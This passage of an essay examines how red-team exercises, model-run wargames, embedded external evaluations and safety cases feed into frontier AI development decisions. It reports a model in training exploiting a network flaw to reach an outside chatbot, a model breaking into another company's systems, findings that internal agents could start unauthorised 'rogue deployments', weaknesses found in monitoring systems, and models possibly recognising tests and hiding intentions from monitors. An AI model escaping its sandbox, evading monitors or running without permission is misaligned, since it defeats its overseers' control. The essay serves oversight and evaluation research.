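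This order resembles the wargamers' cycle, and the replays improve on invented scenarios because their tasks come from actual work. But each review is only as good as its standard for how much evidence is enough. If that standard is low, a model could pass three reviews in a row with clean results that provide little evidence of safety.

Incidents also provide measurements that people running an exercise could only guess at. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to OpenAI, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would help little if most of the delay came from deciding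 whether to give the order. A tabletop exercise with the staff on duty could test how long that decision takes.

Anthropic also publishes its reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Those employees probably knew the model's limits well, but they were few and worked for the company that wanted to use it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the review discussed, so an outside review can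 change a company's published argument for a model even if the company's use of the model stays the same.

A system card can also miss something important. The Mythos 5 card, for example, wrongly described the model as similar to Opus 4.8. Readers could not have found the error from the results alone, but they could have asked whether any test gave the model both an impossible task and a way out of its sandbox.

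The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it connects findings to decisions more explicitly. Developers that sign the safety chapter have to determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they put it on the market. If they are not, the developer has to act, for instance by restricting or withholding the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law on AI transparency. It covers risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as reports on models, responses to incidents and advice from outside experts.

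OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the amount of computing power that triggers legal duties. A finding could therefore require action under one framework but not the other. Red-teamers can make a report more useful by naming the threshold its findings bear on.

### Tracing a finding to a changed decision

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a well-documented case of evidence changing a decision. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and held back its largest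 planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting its safety rules.

After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards. This is a good example of how to use uncertain evidence, because an early sign was enough to justify a delay and further tests before the later result justified a restriction.

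OpenAI's account does not credit role play. The finding about Astra concerned its ability to hack, which testers can measure without a fictional scenario. The July break-in began during a test of hacking ability, but it was much harder to dismiss as an artificial result because the model had access to another company's real systems. Red-teaming led to a documented fix to DALL-E, but no comparable public record links a role-played exercise alone to a delayed or cancelled release. Companies may act on such findings without announcing it, so the lack of a record doesn't show that the exercises have no influence.

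Findings from a model-run game can reach policymakers without a record of their effect on any decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported the eight-country simulations by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. About four months later, a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), put the results in front of officials. To learn whether the results changed anything, one would need a decision that cites them and an account of what the officials would have done otherwise.

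### Who may publish

The public often sees only the findings that a company agrees to release. Until recently, outside testers mostly got access to a model only shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

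OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four such evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest description. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.

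Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because the main model in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so it may know about a danger that the public report leaves out.

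Transluce's right to say which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether the redactions affected its conclusions, reduces the problem because readers at least know where to be cautious. Transluce also worked without payment, which removes one obvious pressure. A weaker one remains because Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a larger assessment, and the two have not yet settled the details. Rubel's doubts about contractors apply here too.

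Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitoring would detect it. Apollo plans two public reports, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may remove supporting evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo will not report what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

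METR will first look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

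Outsiders have already published uncomfortable findings under negotiated access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier assessments. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but not to make those deployments hard to shut down. In another project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

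The right to publish a finding does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if they do not influence development decisions. A company could address this by stating beforehand which results would stop a training run or a release, then reporting what it did when the results came in.

### Safety cases and games between models

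A safety case would make that connection explicit. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to provide structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as something to work towards, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

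One claim in Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is that strong tests and red-teaming do not lead a model to undermine its developers. Another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. If the second claim is false, a clean result is weaker support for the first, because the model could have recognised the test and kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows how games can supply evidence for a safety case by testing the rules that govern a group of AI agents. In each game, three agents decided how much of their resources to contribute to a shared goal. If they contributed too little, a rule determined who was eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, keeping the agents and the task the same and changing only the rule. The average share of agents eliminated differed between the best and worst rules by 22 to 58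 percentage points, depending on the model.

The best rule for one model could be the worst for another. Eliminating the agent with the most resources was the best rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents, but the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. Wording also mattered. With GPT-5.1, naming the agent that would bear the loss raised deliberate elimination of that agent from 22% to 81% of games, although the payoffs were identical. Chen therefore certifies rules only provisionally, for a given model and situation, and lists the remaining risks and what to monitor, which is good practice for any safety case. The game is too simple to show how agents would share work in a real company, but it shows why a company that replaces its model should not assume its old safety case still holds.

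Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues for a much stricter rule: no wargame played by language models should inform planning, military doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The main reason is that a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the game. Errors by the player and the adjudicator can therefore reinforce each other without anyone noticing.

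Matlin names five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, opaque adjudication, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and a failure of strategic imagination. Role collapse probably occurred in Payne's games, since each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Decision laundering would occur if a ministry that had already chosen a policy cited a thousand simulated crises as independent support for it.

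Matlin would still use open-ended games to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. This makes sense because a failure in a game is more informative than a clean result. If an adviser model recommends a nuclear strike in a game because it misread a briefing, that is a good reason to keep it out of a real crisis until someone has investigated. Sensible advice throughout the game would not show that the model is safe to rely on.

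One objection to Matlin's standard is that it would also exclude much human gaming. Few human wargames come with an auditable argument for their validity, and the controllers of Millennium Challenge scripted its ending. A government that banned model-run games but kept acting on such human games would be choosing based on who played rather than on the quality of the evidence. The European Leadership Network views wargames more favourably, as a way to give policymakers good data on AI and nuclear risk where such data are hard to get.

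One reason to treat models more strictly, however, is Panda and Reddie's point that human players bring tacit knowledge and can explain their choices afterwards. Shrivastava and colleagues also cite Brewer and Blair's 1979 warning that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because they cannot capture the complexity of real decisions. Models also make it easy to repeat the same mistake a thousand times, and the number of runs can look impressive. But a model-run game can be easier to audit than a human one, because the organisers can keep every prompt, move and ruling.

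The standard for a game should therefore depend on how its results will be used. If planners use a game only for ideas, it needs no safety case. If officials cite a game as evidence that a plan will work, that an enemy will back down or that a system is safe, Matlin's demand is reasonable, and they should apply it to games with human players too.

### What to ask of a report

A decision-maker who has to act on a role-played exercise can start with these questions:

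- Which decision could this result change, and would the opposite result have changed it?
- Does the report claim that something can happen, how it happens, what makes it more likely, how often it happens, or that it will not happen?
- Did the testers use the same model, safeguards and tools that people will use after release?
- How often does this test catch a model that is known to be dangerous?
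- Did the players have the skill, time and freedom that real attackers would have?
- If the model played itself, did it have a harmless way to finish its task, and did it suspect a test?
- Who scored the results, and did a person check the rulings that mattered most?
- What evidence from outside the exercise supports or contradicts the finding?
- What did the developer remove from the report, and who has seen the full version?
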